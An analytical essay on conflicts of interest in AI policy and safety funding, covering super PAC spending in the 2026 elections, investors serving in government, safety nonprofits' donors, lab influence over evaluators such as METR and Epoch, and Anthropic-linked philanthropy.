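The amount the network raised is less clear. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the figure at more than $75 million. Part of the gap may come from pledges and from an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

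A $50 million donation could make financial sense for Andreessen and Horowitz. If the $15 billion their firm raised in January doubles, the firm's 20 per cent share of the profit would be $3 billion. A strict law that cut the profit by a fifth would cost the firm $600 million, so $50 million is worth spending if it makes such a law about 8 percentage points less likely. The two founders don't receive all of the firm's share, but the firm also has many older funds to protect. They may also be acting out of conviction, since a billionaire who believes that slowing AI leads to deaths would spend the money too.

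Brockman's money makes it harder to describe the dispute as start-ups against incumbents. Before the launch, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs held talks with OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who had also advised Brockman on his political spending. Brockman has described that spending as serving OpenAI's mission. OpenAI and the investors wanted much the same thing on most questions about federal law in 2025. But in November 2026 Brockman joined Sam Altman in proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, which is in tension with funding a group that campaigns for light regulation.

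The network's advertisements rarely argue about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Such an advertisement won't change what voters think about catastrophe, but it can make politicians more careful about what they say, because they learn which positions attract money. Build American AI has tried to influence the debate about AI directly. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported in June 2026 that accounts connected to Build American AI included one that posed as an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence. Build American AI said the accounts weren't a core part of its strategy.

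### Public First Action and Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. The nonprofit has allied super PACs and campaigns for stronger safeguards and export controls on chips. It doesn't disclose its donors, although Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google. It had raised $80 million by the end of June.

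Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Newspapers had widely assumed that the first one could be. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the restriction only when asked whether the donation complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Until then, Public First had benefited from looking better funded for elections than it was.

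The restriction limits election spending less than it seems to. US tax rules bar this type of nonprofit from making electoral politics its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean keeping politics below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections within the limit. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the allied super PAC, which may spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes another committee, which employees fund with up to $5,000 each a year.

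Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the export controls that Public First Action campaigns for, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### What the money bought in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan.

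| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, together with a super PAC that favours data centres | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
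| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | None reported | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat was less of a victory for the investors than it appears. Three AI-focused PACs together spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a critic notes that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result and suggests the group knew it wasn't responsible. The campaign against Bores also made him famous, but it may still have worked as a threat if other legislators concluded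 that a strict AI bill could bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

Both networks did very well in the other primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had yet to compete. Public First's candidates had won everywhere except Manhattan. These results are weak evidence of influence, because a group can get a high success rate by backing favourites. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and thinks it is also used to buy or reward loyalty.

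After the primaries, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, and that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. Graham's opponent had used the AI money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

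The result for policy is uncertain. Fortune (2026) argued after the Manhattan primary that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First. But the two tend to occur together, because states are more likely to act when Congress doesn't. To avoid that patchwork, Leading the Future needs Congress to pass a law that overrides the states.

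### Investors in government

Some investors have helped make AI policy directly. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. The government can generally grant a waiver only if it finds that the official's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work.

David Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures and was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 until March 2026. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him two waivers, which stated that he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets and that the rest was not substantial enough to influence him. The Times objected that his public filings didn't give the value of what he kept.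 Sacks called the report a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

A list of 449 companies without values can't show whether his remaining stake was large or small. Most software companies now have some tie to AI, and many start-ups end up worthless, but one exceptional company can be worth more than the other 448 together. The sales he did make count in his favour, since someone who wanted only to profit from his own policies would have tried to keep the shares.

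Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz from 2021 to 2024 and then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until June 2026. He wrote the administration's AI Action Plan with Sacks and another official. Partners who leave a venture firm often keep a share of the profits from funds raised while they were there, which would give a former partner a stake in hundreds of companies. Krishnan's finances have received much less press coverage than Sacks's, so it is unclear what he kept, sold or had a waiver for. His next job may also have mattered, because he has said he will launch a technology initiative related to AI, and anyone planning that has a reason to stay on good terms with investors. When he left, he said that under Trump "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs.

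Selection probably explains much of this. Trump wanted advisers who favoured rapid development, and venture capital is an obvious place to find them.

### Whether ordinary technology is worth the price

Critics sometimes accuse investors of inconsistency for saying AI is too ordinary to be dangerous while paying prices that make sense only if it is extraordinary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI is ordinary in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", in which they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades.

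The prices are compatible with that view. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price. If investors eventually value it at 25 times its annual profit, and it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of $240 billion a year to justify the price. That is almost as much as Microsoft's revenue of $282 billion in its 2025 financial year. This is a lot to expect of a five-year-old company, but it doesn't require superintelligence. A venture fund needs even less confidence, because it can buy early and make money if one company in 20 succeeds. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly has more reason to hesitate, since a fund must normally sell within about ten years.

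Most accelerationist investors don't claim that AI is ordinary. Andreessen thinks it will transform medicine, science and the economy, and denies that it will turn on people. These views are consistent, because a technology can be powerful without being dangerous. But they also match his interest as a venture investor, who gains if the public believes that AI is both very powerful and very safe.

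The investor Michael Burry, who disclosed large bets against Nvidia and Palantir in 2025, has the opposite stake. Slashdot reports that he dismissed the September call for a slowdown as self-serving, and argued that language models aren't human-level AI and that warnings of danger are hype ahead of share offerings. Someone betting against AI companies gains if the market comes to believe this, but also if fear of catastrophe leads to a pause. His bets alone therefore don't show whether he would want to call the risk high or low.

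### Investors who gain from concern

Some venture investments do better when people worry about AI being hacked or misused. In 2025 Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led an $80 million investment in Irregular, which tests frontier models for security weaknesses. A law that required outside testing would bring such companies customers. But these companies need labs to keep producing models, so their backers would lose from a long pause in development.

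Defence start-ups sell more when governments fear China's AI. Andreessen Horowitz has a fund for companies that serve the national interest, and backs the drone maker Shield AI. Fear of China's AI is usually an argument for building American AI faster. Krishnan called the contest "an existential race with China" while in office. An official can therefore sound alarmed about AI and still want fewer limits on it.

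Even the most accelerationist funds have backed labs that promote themselves as focused on safety. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz invested in Safe Superintelligence, a company with no product whose stated aim is to build superhuman AI safely. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Founders Fund, has warned that fear of technologies such as AI could lead to a tyrannical world government. His fund helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

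## How safety nonprofits depend on the risk being taken seriously

A charity founded to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it much harder to move to other work than a venture fund would to invest in something else. If the danger came to seem small, the charity's donors would give elsewhere and its staff would have to admit that they had spent years on a mistake.

Charities can survive the loss of their original cause. The American foundation behind the March of Dimes paid for much of the work on the polio vaccine, then turned to birth defects when the vaccine succeeded. Cancer charities depend on cancer, and nobody concludes from this that cancer is rare. But doctors can count cancer cases, whereas experts disagree enormously about the danger from AI, and the nonprofits' own staff produce many of the arguments that donors and officials rely on.

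### Who pays for four of the groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the oldest of these groups and probably the most pessimistic. In 2025, two of its leaders published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and about $8 million in 2026. Because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it had gone six years without a fundraiser. It ran one in 2025 because it had about $10 million in reserve and wanted enough for two years of spending.

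MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists donors who have given at least $500,000. They include two anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The list also includes the foundation of Peter Thiel, who now warns against fear of technologies such as AI.

The book sold well, but MIRI's current assets fell from $14.9 million at the end of 2024 to $12.0 million at the end of 2025, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* (2026). That doesn't suggest that warning about AI risk was lucrative that year, though donations prompted by the book may have arrived later.

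The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking labs to pause, has much less need to please donors. Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Half of that sum, earning 4 per cent a year, would give the institute about $13 million a year to spend without asking anyone for money.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, has relied more on a single funder. In *California's Controversial AI Bill*, Friedman put CAIS's grants from Open Philanthropy at around $10 million by July 2024. A group that relies on one foundation has to worry about that foundation's opinion of the risk as well as the public's.

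Of the three nonprofits that still need donors, METR has recently raised the most. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, almost nine times MIRI's planned spending for the year. METR says its supporters include several foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors.

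Donors don't simply pay for alarm, since MIRI is more alarmed than METR but has less money. METR says that humanity could lose control of AI, but it mostly publishes measurements of what models can do. The funding comparison is rough, because testing models costs more than writing books and the money committed to METR may cover several years.

### Three pressures on what nonprofits say

Every group that raises money to prevent a disaster has some incentive to make the disaster sound likely. Volunteers and donors respond to urgency, and a foundation deciding between funding AI safety and malaria prevention needs a reason to choose AI safety.

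Nonprofits also need donors to believe that their work will reduce the risk. A group that puts the chance of catastrophe without its work at 1 per cent can't offer to lower it by more than one percentage point. A group that puts it at 99 per cent has more room to lower it, but people who give such figures usually think that researchers won't learn to control advanced AI in time, so the group's work may lower it only to 98.9 per cent. A research group that says it can cut the risk from 20 per cent to 18 has a stronger appeal to donors than either. A researcher there who privately puts the risk at 60 per cent therefore has a reason to state a lower figure.

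Groups that want to stop the technology can state a much higher chance of catastrophe. They can put the chance if companies go ahead (*p*) at 99 per cent and the chance if companies don't (*q*) near zero. The doubtful part of their appeal is whether anyone can persuade governments to stop the companies.

MIRI spent more than a decade on technical research, then said in January 2024 that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would concentrate on policy and public persuasion. Telling donors that its main programme would probably fail went against MIRI's interest, which counts in favour of its sincerity. The change also left MIRI with a programme that a very high estimate of the risk does not undermine.

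The need to sound moderate can also lower the estimates people give in public. An official who hears "a 99 per cent chance of extinction" may decide that the speaker is a crank and stop taking meetings. A policy adviser who believes the chance is 50 per cent may say 10, which is alarming enough to justify a law, or may leave extinction out and talk about cyberattacks. In a 2025 essay, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", MIRI's president, Nate Soares, complained that people in AI policy often hid how worried they were. He argued that speaking plainly would work better.

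Soares has a stake in this, since MIRI's reputation depends on speaking plainly. Nobody seems to have measured how often advisers shade their estimates, and an adviser who does so has no reason to disclose it.

### What staff could earn elsewhere

Money doesn't easily explain why engineers at nonprofits warn about AI, since they could probably earn more at the AI companies. The average Anthropic employee's equity at the listing would be worth six times MIRI's 2025 spending, and even a typical employee probably held more than MIRI's entire planned spending for 2026. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, writes that it needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs and competes directly with the labs to hire them.

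This is good evidence about people whom the labs would hire, but weak evidence about campaigners and fundraisers, for whom a job at a safety charity may be the best-paid one available. Some nonprofit staff also expect to join a lab later. The prospect of a lab salary gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which would tend to soften what they say.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

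Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, could profit more directly from concern about AI risk. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have required outside auditors. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for securing AI systems. The company launched publicly in July 2024, while legislators were still debating the bill.

Friedman, writing in the technology publication Pirate Wires, called Gray Swan "an AI safety compliance company" and described a potentially significant conflict of interest. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, the charge was that the bill would have required companies to use the kind of auditing tools Gray Swan was developing.

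Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it had no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor, and did not design its products to meet the bill's requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser.

Gray Swan's denial addresses only part of the charge, because a law that made developers nervous about safety could have brought the company customers even if it never audited anyone. Hendrycks's divestment is more persuasive because it removed whatever he might have gained. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, values the equity he gave up at about $20 million. That figure is hard to check, since the company had launched little more than a week before.

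Hendrycks gave up the shares only after critics had complained, so the episode doesn't show what he would have done if nobody had noticed. But he had told TIME the previous year that he advised Elon Musk's xAI for $1 a year and held no equity in it, to avoid conflicts of interest. Giving up the shares couldn't remove his other stakes in the bill, which were his reputation and his cause.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

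Groups that test models need things only AI companies can give them, such as early access to a model or to internal records. Their donors want findings that matter, but a company can stop cooperating with an evaluator that embarrasses it.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, ran into trouble over a contract with OpenAI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems so hard that leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

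An Epoch contractor using the name Meemi wrote a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objecting that many people who worked on the problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later said that Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 launch. But it also said that the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open with them.

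OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised orally not to train its models on the problems. Even so, a company that can study most of the problems and solutions in advance has an advantage over one that can't. Outsiders didn't know OpenAI had this access when they read the o3 result.

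Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI's earlier score was inflated. Still, Epoch published a result that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, its customer. Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI* relays a TechCrunch report that most of Epoch's money came from Open Philanthropy, so Epoch didn't depend on OpenAI for survival when it accepted the secrecy.

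The effect on Epoch's view of catastrophe is unclear. A high score on a hard test helps OpenAI sell its models, but people who fear those models can cite it too.

### METR's payment rules

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, or donations from employees of frontier labs. The second rule has become expensive since Anthropic's listing, because many of Anthropic's newly rich employees plan to donate. METR also receives money through pooled funds, where outsiders can't easily trace the original donors.

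METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which the companies normally charge for. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and that free use worth millions of dollars is a form of payment. Gyges thinks METR's social ties are the bigger problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees.

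Gyges also traces METR's funding. Open Philanthropy funded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Gyges suspects that Coefficient, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, always meant this money for METR, but admits having no proof.

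Refusing cash probably doesn't remove all of METR's bias. In Moore and colleagues' company valuation experiment, agents paid a flat fee still leaned towards their client's side. METR's staff aren't Anthropic's agents, but people who work with friends at a company may find it hard to think badly of it.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get much the same access as employees. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) says that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic likened them to the examiners regulators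 place inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, however, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

The new terms were stricter for Anthropic than the terms for two reviews that METR published over the following weeks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four outside groups, including METR.

| Work | What the company may do | Result |
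|---|---|---|
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, published 20 October | Veto publication or redact anything | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Redact a few categories, such as customer data and model designs, but not veto; METR may criticise the redactions | Work had only begun |
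| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November | Redact confidential information and ask for delays | Work had only begun |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto and said Anthropic's comments had not changed any of their conclusions. An unused veto can still affect a review if reviewers avoid saying things that might provoke it, though nothing suggests that these reviewers did.

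The redactions in November mattered more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since an explanation of how a lab doubled its pace would help its competitors. But a company with something embarrassing to hide would probably give the same reason, and readers can't tell which is the case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

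METR has criticised Anthropic anyway. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said in the public version of a report in August that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

An evaluator that publishes criticism like this may still be holding some back. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected a pilot assessment in which several of them took part. METR let companies drop out silently and was selective about which redactions it contested. Both choices favoured the companies, but the pilot might not have happened otherwise.

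### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also pressure nonprofits that never asked them for access. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to several groups that had criticised it, including Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigned for SB 53. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces an account by Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who says he was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy arrived with the papers.

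Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion into a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. The subpoena asked for documents about any part Musk had in founding Encode and any communications with him or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said none existed. He also said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, and accused it of using the lawsuit to intimidate the law's supporters.

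Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. According to The Decoder's summary, he said Encode had made itself part of the case by siding with Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode had ties to competitors. Kwon said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53, only commented on how it should fit with other standards.

His explanation is reasonable as far as Musk is concerned, since a company is entitled to ask whether a billionaire who is suing it also funds its critics. The explanation is less convincing for the messages about SB 53, because the lawsuit wasn't about that law.

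The Midas Project, the watchdog group, also received a subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the company's restructuring. The restructuring was at least the subject of Musk's lawsuit, but OpenAI would also have learned from the list who was talking to its critics. Former employees who feared being on it therefore had a reason to stop talking to them.

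Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

For a nonprofit with a handful of staff, answering such a demand can take weeks of work and much of the year's legal budget. That is a reason to be careful about criticising OpenAI or supporting its opponents in court, but not to state a lower chance of catastrophe. Calvin waited until SB 53 became law to tell the full story.

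## Safety funders who own shares in AI companies

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from people who own shares in AI companies, mainly Anthropic. In September 2026 critics made this a public accusation. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. Bass (2026) wrote on X that Anthropic's rising value enriches a foundation, which funds groups that alarm the public and groups that test models, and that the alarm in turn helps Anthropic.

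### Dustin Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the couple's fortune supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away, and that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Most of Coefficient's past giving was unrelated to AI.

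Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* estimates that the couple gave $63.6 million to AI safety in 2024, about 60 per cent of the funding from outside the labs. Their share has probably risen since. Coefficient's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants in 2026. Longterm Wiki estimates that all other donors give very roughly $70 million a year. Even if those donors now gave five times as much, Good Ventures would supply about three-quarters of the total, though some of its $1 billion may go to work that the older estimates left out.

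In 2021 Moskovitz became one of Anthropic's first investors. In 2025 he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki. Bass says that about 16 months later Good Ventures' stake was worth more than $7.7 billion and made up most of its portfolio. Bass is hostile to Anthropic, and the portfolio claim is hard to check, but the growth is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. A $500 million stake that grew in proportion would have reached $7.8 billion, less some dilution from new shares. If Good Ventures had sold nothing by November, its stake was worth almost $11 billion at the offer price.

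Moving the shares into a nonprofit means Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the gains on themselves. But Good Ventures can make larger grants when Anthropic does well.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. He also served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025).

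Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as other players. But an organisation whose main funder has billions of dollars in one lab has an institutional stake in that lab, though Berger himself may not have the same personal stakes as others.

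### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, in which Moskovitz also took part. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Longterm Wiki estimated that the fund provided about a quarter of AI safety funding and Tallinn's direct giving another 8 per cent, but both percentages must have fallen if Good Ventures is now giving $1 billion a year. The current size of Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is unclear.

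The fund partly limits his influence over individual grants. Several evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and the fund combines their estimates to divide the money.

Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. One of his reasons is that he has more to give when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when he thinks the money is most needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that $1 of bonds will be worth $1.50 whatever happens, while $1 of AI shares will be worth $3 if AI advances quickly and nothing if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average return is the same. But if a safety grant does three times as much good when AI advances quickly, the expected good from each investment is

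bonds: 0.5 × 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 3

shares: 0.5 × 3 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 4.5.

The shares do 50 per cent more good without earning more on average. This argument assumes that the donor can't affect the speed of AI. But some safety groups try to slow AI down, and if a donor funds one that succeeds, he loses money on his AI shares.

Tallinn seems to have accepted that possibility. His published funding priorities have included speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, both of which would probably lower the value of his shares. He has also acknowledged that an investment signals approval. He discussed the problem with MIRI's leaders before he invested in Anthropic, and later wrote that it wasn't obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined.

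### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's founders were interested in charity long before they were rich. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan discussed which causes could do the most good while sharing a car as doctoral students. Many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four other labs combined.

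Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares in the company to charity. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they held about 1.69 billion shares between them and that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. The founders together control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help direct that vote. A founder could therefore keep the pledge, and give up most of their personal wealth in Anthropic, without losing that power.

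Canelakes reports that the company's matching programme for staff adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each one a newer employee pledges. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money already given to charity while the donor recommends where it goes. The donor can't take the money back, but no law requires the accounts to pay out a minimum each year, so working charities may wait a long time for it.

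Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may support nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups, including workers affected by AI. Anthropic owns the fund outright and hasn't said when it will start paying out.

The table uses the 23 November closing price of $87.64. The figures for staff pledges and the company's match are based on a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cites.

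| Channel | Value | Loss if the price falls 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Company match on staff pledges | $49 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Staff pledges | $21 billion | $2.1 billion |

A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the Public Benefit Fund more than Coefficient has ever given away. The shares have been volatile, so such a fall is quite possible.

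A large rise in Anthropic's share price could both increase the value of the fund's shares and bring it more of them. Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2 per cent of the company for each 50 per cent rise above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the $83 offer price. The first addition would therefore come at about $124.50 a share, when the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion and the new ones roughly $42 billion. A 42 per cent rise from the November price could thus almost double the fund's value.

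### Why a pledge doesn't remove the stake

Suppose an employee owns shares worth *H* and pledges a fraction *f* of them, and the company adds *m* shares for every one she pledges. Let *w* be the value she places on a dollar for her cause compared with a dollar for herself. If the share price changes by a fraction *r*, her gain or loss in terms of her own money is

*r* × *H* × [(1 − *f*) + *w* × *f* × (1 + *m*)].

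The part in square brackets equals 1 if an employee pledges nothing. If she pledges half her shares and the company matches them three for one, it becomes 0.5 + 2*w*. An employee who doesn't care about the charity (*w* = 0) has then halved her stake in the share price. One who values a dollar for the charity at 25 cents of her own has the same stake as before, and one who values both dollars equally has a stake two and a half times as large. Matching gives charities more money, but it also gives the most altruistic employees the most reason to want a high share price.

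A pledge to donate shares without matching, such as a founder's pledge of 80 per cent of their shares, reduces the donor's stake if they value their own money more than the charity's. A founder with billions may not value their own money more, since another billion would hardly change how they live.

A pledge to give shares to AI safety groups is less likely to make an employee oppose a pause in AI development than a pledge of the same size to malaria charities. An employee giving to malaria charities would see a pause only as a loss of money for bed nets. If she were giving to safety groups, she might think the pause did more for safety than the lost donations could have done.

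Selling the shares removes the stake more effectively than giving them away. A donor-advised fund can usually sell donated shares and buy a range of other investments, so that Anthropic's share price no longer affects the charity. The lockup delays this for most staff. Donors who expect the price to rise will also be tempted to wait, and Tallinn's argument about fast progress would be a reason to do so.

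### Alarm about AI and tact about Anthropic

Safety groups have some reason to tell donors that AI is dangerous. If their donors' wealth depends on Anthropic, the groups also have a reason not to criticise that company harshly. A group that responded to both incentives would warn about AI in general, present Anthropic as the responsible exception and save its sharpest criticism for OpenAI. But a group might also say the same things because it thinks Anthropic behaves better.

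Bass says that METR can't afford to harm Anthropic because its funders depend on the company's shares. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing group gets $4 million a year from a foundation with half its assets in one lab. The group publishes a harsh report that cuts the lab's share price by 1 per cent. The foundation loses 0.5 per cent of its assets, and if it reduces all its grants in proportion, the group loses

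0.005 × $4,000,000 = $20,000.

If the report also carries a 5 per cent chance of annoying the foundation so much that it ends the grant, the expected loss from that is

0.05 × $4,000,000 = $200,000.

The foundation's displeasure costs ten times as much as the fall in the share price. Bass's argument therefore depends mostly on whether funders punish criticism, and he gives no example of a funder doing so. His statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong if meant literally, because METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

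Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said Coefficient doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may instead doubt that protests work. Transformer also quotes an anonymous forum user who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and says PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much of Anthropic's money.

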